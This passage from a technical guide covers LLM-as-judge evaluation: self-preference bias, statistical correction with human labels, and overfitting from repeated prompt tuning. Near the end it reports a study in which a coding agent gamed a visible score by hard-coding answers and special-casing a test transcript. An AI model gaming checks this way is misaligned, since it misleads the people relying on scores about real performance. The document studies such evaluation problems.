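Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report the largest effect in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had 12 models judge whether their own and each other's programs would pass 5,685 tests, then compared the verdicts with the real test results. For each judge, they divided the share of failed tests it wrongly marked as passed on its own programs by the same share on programs from unrelated models. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For four of the judges, it wasn't significantly above 1.

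GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Because it programs well, it tends to fail only on hard problems, where it may also be unable to spot the bug as a judge. Weaker models also fail on easy problems, where GPT-5 can spot the bug. That difference alone would push the ratio above 1. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still 14, 15 and 7 in the three hardest groups, and 0 in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with individual models of similar ability, in one version using only tests that both models had failed. They report that self-preference weakened in some comparisons but never disappeared.

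GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 9 for failing programs by GPT-5, another OpenAI model, compared with 6 for its own. Favouring its own writing can't explain the higher ratio for GPT-5's programs. GPT-5's bugs may be harder to find, or the two models may share misconceptions about code.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about 4.7th on average, while Sol ranked them 1.7th. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but they already placed those answers about second, which left little room for a larger difference.

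Comparing how different judges rank the same answer prevents a model from looking biased just because it writes good answers. But there was no answer key, and the physicians' review is incomplete. A model may rank its own answer higher because it relies on the same medical claims when judging as when answering, and on some questions those claims may be right.

The preference can extend to text that the judge didn't write. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models and never let a judge assess its own text. Judges still gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, word for word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't treat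 this as proof of causation. Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference among only the text that was most predictable to the judges.

Some LLM judges favour their own answers, while others are biased against them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. Of 20 judges, 8 chose their own answers more often than a baseline predicted, 9 less often, and 3 about as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest bias against its own answers. However, the baseline reflects how a judge chooses among other models' answers in general, so a model whose style every judge likes will seem to favour itself.

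*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in all 12 models it tested on image captions. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-oss-120B scored its own news summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus. Only one model judged its own work in that experiment, so it could have missed a small effect.

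### Telling the judge who wrote it

An agent's scaffold often tells a model that it is reviewing its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of that information by itself, which required material without a recognisable writing style. The researchers had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then asked the same models to score the selections from 1 to 7.

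Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. But some models made better selections, and some judges were stricter. After adjusting for both, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two included, it was 0.18 points, but it was not significant in a version of the analysis that let the effect vary between judges.

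Chae and colleagues then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one another model's, and presented each under two labels. Calling a selection "your own" raised its score by 0.43 points compared with attributing it to "another language model". True and false labels worked equally well:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
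|---|---:|---:|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another's. For six judges, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them, compared with no label. GPT-5.5 only marked down work attributed to others, and Claude Opus 4.7 only marked up work attributed to itself. In a repeat with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

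When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The two results may be compatible, because Chae and colleagues told the judge that the work was its own, whereas a judge shown "gpt-5.6-sol" has to recognise the name as its own. Hiding names therefore does little to reduce the bias found in blind grading, but a team should still remove phrases such as "your previous answer" from a judge's prompt. This is easy to do, and a false label can shift the score as much as a true one.

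### Choosing a judge

A judge from another vendor removes any advantage an agent gets from being graded by its own model or a closely related one. This matters most when the shop compares agents built on different models. If it uses GPT-5 to choose between a GPT-5 agent and a Claude agent, only the GPT-5 agent can benefit. On a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points out of 100. If the shop is only comparing two prompts for the same agent, both get the bonus, so it should largely cancel out.

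Changing vendors does much less to reduce guessing. When Roytburg and colleagues removed Qwen2.5-72B's own answers from the MMLU comparison, the chance of a wrong vote was still 43%. A judge that knew the answers would get nearly all of those questions right. Models from different companies often fail on the same questions, so a replacement of similar ability may guess on many of them too.

Panels of judges reduce self-preference but do not eliminate it. A majority vote of judges from five model families cut the ratio for GPT-5's failing programs from 20 to about 4. Koyama and colleagues also recommend combining judges, and Awuni and colleagues advise against letting one candidate's model family dominate the panel. Ansari and colleagues suggest publishing each judge's results separately so that readers can see whether a ranking depends on the choice of judge.

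Yang and colleagues instead had judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, then used the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking the judge to reason first is less dependable. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, reasoning first raised Qwen2.5-7B's excess preference for its own answers from 9 to 19 points on mathematics, but eliminated that excess on MMLU.

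The shop can run the same kind of control on its own judge. It needs runs by its own agent that staff have marked as failures, and similarly serious failures on the same cases by an agent built on another vendor's model. The judge grades both sets without labels. If it passes 60% of its own model's failures and 58% of the other's, changing vendors would help little, and the shop would do better to give the judge better evidence or find a more capable judge. If the figures are 60% and 30%, changing vendors is worth trying.

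## Correcting a judge's score with human labels

Any judge the shop chooses will get some verdicts wrong. If staff label a sample of runs, the shop can estimate how often the judge errs and correct the judge's figure for the overall share of bad runs. This can fix the rates on a dashboard or a comparison between two agents. It can't fix a filter meant to stop individual bad refunds, because the correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

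### Working back from the flagged rate

Let π be the true share of bad runs, r the judge's recall, and s its specificity, meaning the share of good runs that it passes. The judge flags a share r of the bad runs and, by mistake, a share 1 − s of the good ones. The share it flags overall is therefore

f = πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)

Solving for π gives

π = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the shop's judge has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 6% of runs. The corrected defect rate is 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, nearly three times the rate on the dashboard. The raw rate would be too high if fewer than about 2.6% of runs were bad, because the judge's false alarms would then outnumber the defects it missed.

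Dividing by 0.23 also magnifies the noise. With 500 runs, the standard error of the flagged rate is √(0.06 × 0.94/500), or about 1.1 percentage points. Dividing raises it to 4.6 points, so the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 8% to 26%, even if the shop knows the judge's recall and specificity exactly.

In practice the shop has to estimate both. Say staff label another 240 runs, chosen at random, and find 40 bad ones, of which the judge flagged 10, and 200 good ones, of which it flagged 4. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that accounts for this. With n judged runs, m₁ labelled bad runs and m₀ labelled good ones, it is

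[f(1 − f)/n + π²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)²s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)²

The standard error rises to 7.8 points, and the interval runs from about 2% to 33%. Having the judge grade a million more runs would reduce the standard error only to 6.3 points.

The staff would have done better to use only their own labels, which showed 40 bad runs in 240, or 16.7%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected score beats the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited runs, both must be at least 85% for the corrected score to be better, even in the most favourable case, where half the runs are bad. By the same formula, they must be about 90% if 17% of runs are bad, and 96% if 5% are.

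Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. They used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models they tested, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

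### Where the formula breaks down

The denominator, r + s − 1, is the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. When J is zero, the judge flags good and bad runs equally often, so the flagged rate contains no information about the defect rate. Taking the benchmark's scoring as the truth, Im's main judge flagged 7.7% of the bad runs and 1.5% of the good ones, so its J was only about 0.06. With a J that small, a defect rate corrected from a sample of 500 runs would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, before including any uncertainty in recall and specificity.

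The formula can also return a negative number. If the shop's judge flagged only 1% of runs, less than its 2% false-alarm rate, the corrected defect rate would be −4%. Chance can cause this when few runs are bad, but so can a change in the judge since staff measured its false-alarm rate. Rounding the estimate up to zero hides the sign that the judge may have changed.

If a judge flags nothing, the numerator is s − 1, which can't be positive. This happened to Zhang and colleagues when the release gate for their ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations. They argue that a flag rate of zero can't bound the true defect rate without independent human data. Knowing the judge's recall makes a bound possible. If the shop's judge still catches 25% of bad runs and flags none of 500, fewer than about 2.4% of runs are bad, with 95% confidence. But a judge with 98% specificity should raise about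 ten false alarms on 500 good runs, so the shop should first check that the judge is still working.

### Adding the average error back

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that avoids the division. Let F be 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if a person calls the run bad. With N unlabelled runs and n labelled ones, the estimate is

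(1/N) Σ Fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − Fⱼ)

The first term is the judge's average on the unlabelled runs, and the second is the human score minus the judge's score, averaged over the labelled ones. In the shop's 240 labelled runs, staff found 40 bad runs and the judge flagged 14, a difference of 10.8 percentage points. Adding this to the 6% gives an estimate of 16.8% bad runs. If the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored, the estimate is right on average, whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes.

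Being right on average doesn't make it more precise than the labels alone. It is more precise only if

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n < Var(Y)/n

When N is very large, the first term is negligible, and the judge's verdicts make the estimate more precise if the difference between human and judge varies less than the human labels do. In the shop's sample, these variances are 0.130 and 0.139, so unlimited verdicts would help a little. With only 500, using the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise.

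A refinement from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, gives the judge a weight, λ. The estimate becomes the average human label plus λ times the difference between the judge's flagged rates on the unlabelled and labelled runs. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) Var(F)]

which is 0.39 for the shop.

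| Method | Estimated defect rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judge verdicts | 6.0% | 1.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 17.4% | 7.8 |
| Human labels only | 16.7% | 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 16.7% | 2.3 |

The raw verdicts give the worst estimate despite having the smallest standard error, because a standard error doesn't measure bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled runs are a random sample of the same data.

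Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ may not help when labels are few, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from those same labels. The claim by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" therefore holds only in large samples. For normally distributed data and unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.06 with 240. It is only a rough guide for pass/fail verdicts, which aren't normally distributed, but the shop's correlation of 0.37 is well above the threshold for 240 labels. Mani and colleagues also found that the intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels set both the weight and the estimate. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting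 the labels into halves and using each half to set the weight for the other.

Both versions go wrong if the labelled runs aren't representative. If the labelled set had equal numbers of good and bad runs, the average difference between staff and judge would be much larger, and unweighted prediction-powered inference would put the defect rate above 40%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 17%, because it uses only the judge's recall and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues favour it because teams often collect labels once and then score data with a different defect rate.

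### Error rates borrowed from another agent

It is therefore tempting to measure a judge's recall and specificity once and reuse them for every new agent. This works only if the judge treats the agents alike, and judges tend to miss more of the errors they would make themselves. If the true rates for the new agent are r′ and s′, the corrected defect rate is off by

[π(r′ − r) − (1 − π)(s′ − s)] / (r + s − 1)

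Suppose a new agent fails on the same 17.4% of runs as the old one, but the judge catches only 15% of its failures instead of 25%. The judge flags 4.3% of runs. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 9.8%, so the new agent appears to have cut failures almost in half. Small changes in specificity distort the estimate as much, because most runs are good. A drop from 98% to 96% would add about 7 points.

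*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions. A judge read their reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct one. A third of the questions were the labelled sample. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

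| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels split between the models | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

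In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and borrowing Qwen's error rates made the mistake much larger. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which was a warning against borrowing. In mathematics, the gap in J was small enough to be chance, yet correcting with borrowed error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead that it didn't have.

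PPI++ did best, although its biology interval also misses the true lead. The method is right on average over random splits of the questions, so the labelled third may have been unrepresentative. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval, and making weaker claims when either looks bad.

This kind of check needs more labels than most teams will have. If the shop had 40 labelled bad runs from each agent, a fall in recall from 25% to 15% would be only about one standard error. The shop would need roughly 250 bad runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. A team that can label that many runs might as well estimate each agent's defect rate directly.

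### How many labels a judge can save

Better statistics can't fully make up for a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider every unbiased method that combines a random sample of human labels with any number of pass/fail verdicts from a judge. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels, the judge can make the labels worth at most

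1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. For the shop's judge, ρ² is about 0.13, so its 240 labels could be worth at most 277. The judge agrees with the staff on 86% of runs, which sounds much more useful than that.

Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's pass rate. Using such a judge therefore helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

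The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad runs. Its mistakes are false alarms and missed bad runs, and every bad run is either missed or caught. The missed runs count toward both totals, so the judge must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches bad runs, and at most half of its flags are right. Even if it catches every bad run and exactly half of its flags are right, ρ² is (½ − π)/(1 − π), which is always below one half.

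The condition becomes harder to avoid as agents improve. If an agent handles 98% of requests correctly, a judge has to agree with people on more than 98% of runs to avoid it. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass/fail verdicts, the ceiling rose above two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The ceiling depends on how the judge compares with the agent, so a newer judge doesn't raise it when the agent is equally new.

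A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more when checking a task is easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, it can reduce that number by at most a factor of four.

### Choosing which runs to label

The labelled sample should include runs that the judge passed. If staff review only the flagged runs, the team learns how many flags are correct but not how many bad runs the judge missed. In the shop's sample, the judge had passed 30 of the 40 bad runs.

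A purely random sample contains few examples of rare failures. Zhang and colleagues estimate that calibrating the judge of their ordering agent would take about 200 labelled turns. If 5% of those turns were bad, the sample would contain about ten bad turns, and a recall of 25% measured on those ten would have a standard error of 14 points.

The shop can label extra cases from groups where it expects more errors, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of requests. Suppose 10% of requests concern orders past the 30-day limit, and the agent mishandles half of these and 13% of the rest. A random sample of 240 would include about 24 late orders. If staff instead label 80 late orders and 160 others, the standard error for late orders falls from 10 percentage points to under 6, and the standard error for the overall rate barely changes. The overall error rate is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90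 × 13%, or 16.7%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 25%.

The shop shouldn't look for extra bad runs among those the judge flagged, because the judge has already caught all of them and its measured recall would be far too high. Recall may also differ between late orders and others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a maximum-likelihood method that includes the judge's true- and false-positive rates and can allow for differences between groups of outputs.

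Every method described so far treats the human label as correct. If staff overlook a defect, the corrected score won't account for it either. In Zhang and colleagues' check with two annotators, the kappa for whether a conversation contained a defect was 0.61. The annotators disagreed on 8 of 80 conversations, and in 7 of those, one had caught a real defect that the other missed. If the eight defects they both flagged were real, the less thorough annotator missed at least 6 of 15. The shop could gauge how serious this problem is by having two people independently label at least part of the sample.

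Other disagreements come from the policy. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that evaluators usually reduce several ratings to one gold label, even when more than one rating is reasonable. If 12 of the shop's 240 runs are ambiguous in this way, counting them all as bad instead of good raises the human defect rate by 5 percentage points. Reporting both rates is more informative than using a majority vote.

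When the shop replaces its judge, it can score the stored runs with the new one and keep the human labels. When the shop changes the agent, staff need to label a fresh sample, because the old labels are for the old agent's runs. This includes changes to the prompt or tools as well as the model, since any of these can change which mistakes the agent makes and how many the judge catches. To compare two versions of the agent, staff should label runs from both on the same test cases, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

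## How repeated tuning overfits a golden dataset

Suppose the shop runs its agent on the same 100 refund requests after every change to the prompt, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Even if no test case has leaked to the model and every grade is correct, the score will drift above the agent's real pass rate, because some changes raise the score only by luck and the shop keeps those too.

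### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose the shop writes 20 prompts, and the agent would handle 70% of customers' requests correctly with any of them. On 100 randomly chosen cases, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, at 78.6%. The shop would report an improvement of nearly nine points, although the true rate is still 70%.

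In general, if k scores each have a standard error of σ, the highest exceeds the true rate on average by at most

σ√(2 ln k)

To see why, let M be the largest of the k errors. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all k errors X. If the errors are normally distributed, each term in that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tM) is at most k times that. By Jensen's inequality, the average of M is then at most (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/σ, and it holds even if the scores aren't independent.

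| Equally good prompts | Best score, 100 cases | Upper bound, 100 cases | Best score, 400 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 75.3% | 78.2% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 81.2% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.9% | 87.0% | 77.4% |

Testing 1,000 prompts instead of 20 on 100 cases inflates the best score by about six more points. The number of cases matters more, because quadrupling it halves the inflation.

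Real variants of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same cases, so their scores aren't independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors were independent. If the shop's prompts agree on 85% of cases, their scores have a correlation of 0.64. That reduces the inflation by a factor of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the best of the 20 prompts scores about 75% instead of 78.6%.

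Usually some prompts really are better than others, so choosing the top scorer helps, but by less than its score suggests. Suppose the prompts' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points around a mean of 70%. If the errors in their scores are independent, the top scorer of 20 prompts would score about 80% but have a true pass rate of about 73%.

Rerunning the winning prompt on the same 100 cases would expose a win that came from the agent happening to have a good run. But a prompt that suits these particular cases unusually well would get the same high score again, so the rerun wouldn't reveal the problem.

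### When each change builds on the last

The calculation assumes that the shop wrote all 20 prompts before it saw any scores. Teams normally write each new prompt in response to earlier results, which can inflate the score far more.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing a holdout set can lead to overfitting, even when the data is pure noise. The experiment used 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned by coin flip, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but only 50% accurate on fresh data, because the labels were random.

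Each attribute was slightly correlated with the right labels by chance, and combining 500 of them added up these small correlations. The same would happen if the shop tested 50 one-sentence additions separately, kept each one that raised the score by a case, and put them all in one prompt. For k variants fixed in advance and n cases, Mania and colleagues put the possible error at roughly √(ln k/n). When later variants depend on earlier scores, it can be as large as √(k/n). With 500 variants and 10,000 cases, these errors are 2.5 and 22 percentage points.

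### Limiting what the scores reveal

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through a program that compares a variant's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the variant hasn't overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, the program stops returning scores. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

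Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and watch a public leaderboard. Written for pass rates instead of error rates, it works like this:

1. Choose a margin η and start without a published score.
2. Score the new variant on the hidden cases.
3. If it is the first variant, or beats the published score by more than η, publish its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
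4. Otherwise, publish the old score again.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the next variant.

An entrant whose variant gains half a point learns nothing from it, so small lucky gains can't accumulate. With a margin of 5 points, the score can also rise only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many variants people submit.

A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically. The margin is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new variant and the best one so far, divided by the square root of the number of cases. If a new prompt fixes 10 of the shop's 100 cases and breaks 5, the gain of 5 points exceeds the margin of 3.9, so the new score counts. Blum and Hardt tested this version with an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that raise the score, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard soon showed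 a large false improvement and the Ladder only a small one. On 1,785 real entries to a photo-rating competition, the two methods ranked the leaders almost identically.

Neither method suits a golden dataset of 100 cases. To guarantee scores to within 10 points for 20 variants with 95% confidence, the formulas in the two papers require nearly 30,000 cases for the Ladder and over a million for Thresholdout. These are worst-case guarantees, and both methods did well in experiments with far fewer cases, though still thousands. The Ladder also can't remove the luck in picking the best of a ready-made list. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) adds that the published best score still leaks information about the hidden data, and describes an attack that exploits this leak.

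The shop can still apply the principle that a test stays useful longer when it reveals less. A list of failed cases gives a prompt writer the most to fit, an exact score gives less, and a yes or no to "is it better by the margin?" gives much less still.

### Why image benchmarks lasted

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets, and theory suggested that the resulting scores might be poor measures of accuracy on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

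Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Later models therefore lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

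Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two, shows entrants their scores on one part, and decides the winner on the other. The two scores were nearly always close, even in competitions with up to 35,000 entries. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. In one of these, the two parts weren't comparable. Three had a part with only 90 to 209 examples, and the fifth had about 4,000 examples from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples.

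One explanation for this durability is that the classifiers resembled one another, as Mania and colleagues found. Another, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the "leaderboard principle", is that researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test set only to check for a clear improvement are in effect running the Ladder by hand.

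### Whether agents are different

Golden datasets for agents lack most of these protections. The 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends for a first set are far fewer than 10,000. Kaggle's entrants couldn't see the right answers to the test examples, while someone tuning an agent usually reads the failed runs next to the gold annotations and writes instructions to fix the failures. An extra page of instructions in the prompt could also contain the correct outcomes for all 100 of the shop's cases.

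How much a tuner overfits may depend heavily on the length of what it keeps. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran and Roth (2026) had AI research agents search for good machine-learning models on eight datasets, checking repeatedly against the same validation set. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a very short prompt about the winning approach. The fresh agent could generally match the original performance, so the approach can't have depended on many details of the validation cases. When Bertran and Roth deliberately made the first agent overfit, short prompts no longer reproduced its results. This suggests that a brief general rule is safer to keep than a long list of exceptions, even if both raise the score equally.

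Tests of automated tuning in 2026 had mixed results. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned a prompt on 24 tasks and then tested it on 500 tasks about different topics. The score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The paper attributes the difference to selecting the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that automatically rewriting an agent's scaffold brought no benefit on new tasks. The process rewrote the scaffold using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and chose a version using another 10. On the remaining 34, the chosen version gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level with GPT-5.4, and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. One task out of 34 is 2.9 points, so the test rules out a large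 benefit but could miss a modest one. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that the prompt optimizer GEPA made strong gains on a first set of tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, but that this tuning helped little or hurt performance when new tasks were introduced.

### Two coding agents and a visible score

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, looked at what the tuning produced. They had coding agents write part of an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The program must use a noisy speech-recognition transcript to identify the verses the user recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that aren't recitation. The score is the sum of the errors on these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5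 had three runs each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

In the first study, the agents tuned their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the score, and the failure report listed the correct verses. Codex's programs scored better, averaging 0.007 to Claude's 0.078, but they had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none. One Codex program recognised a single garbled transcript and returned the answer for it. After 13 experiments, around the point where Claude stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained the rest of its lead later.

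For the second study, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and held out 107. They also removed the correct verses from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out set, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's programs no longer contained memorised verse numbers.

| Run | Tuning score | Held-out score | Held-out score without the rejection part |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
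| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex would have a much larger gap between tuning and held-out scores than Claude, and it did (0.231 compared with 0.052). But the difference comes mostly from one recording that Codex's second program should have rejected. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so each mistake lowered the score by 0.5. Without that mistake, Codex's average gap is 0.065, barely larger than Claude's.

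They also predicted that Codex's lead would shrink or reverse on held-out data, and they count this as half confirmed. Codex's average was worse than Claude's, though not significantly, and its median was better. Without the rejection part, Codex was more consistent and had a better average (0.085, against 0.121 for Claude). The third prediction, that both agents would still greatly improve on the starting program, clearly held.

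Codex's very low tuning scores were therefore poor predictors of how well its programs would do on new recordings, but the programs weren't bad. The extra tuning seems to have neither helped nor harmed them. This may not be typical, since the comparison covered three runs per agent on one task.

The study also can't show what stopped the memorising. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure", but they had changed four things at once, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Hiding the correct verses may have mattered more, since it left the agents much less to memorise.

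The best program is now in the app, where it replaced one that people had built over months. The researchers chose it by its held-out score from 12 runs, which included two other coding tools. Because they picked the best of 12 scores, its 0.079 probably slightly overstates how good the program is, but the old program's 0.760 is so much worse that this wouldn't change the decision.

### Nine cases and two cases

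*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which language models diagnose an agent's failures and rewrite its prompt. The largest test had 100 contract-editing cases, 81 for tuning and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the tuning cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. Wahi considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence and calls it the one place where the evidence supports a claim that the improvement generalises.

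The gains were 9 of 81 cases and 2 of the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain could only move in steps of one case, or about 5.3 percentage points, so the close match between the two percentages is less impressive than it looks. Each figure also comes from a single run, and rerunning an unchanged agent typically moved the result by up to one case. Even if exactly two held-out cases changed from fail to pass and none changed back, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The result is encouraging, but it is also compatible with no real gain on new cases.

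The system's other holdouts had four to eight cases, and Wahi says these reveal little beyond gross failure. They can also miss a gross failure. If a bad edit cuts an agent's true pass rate from 80% to 60%, and the two versions' results are independent, the worse version will score at least as high as the original 40% of the time on four held-out cases and 27% of the time on eight.

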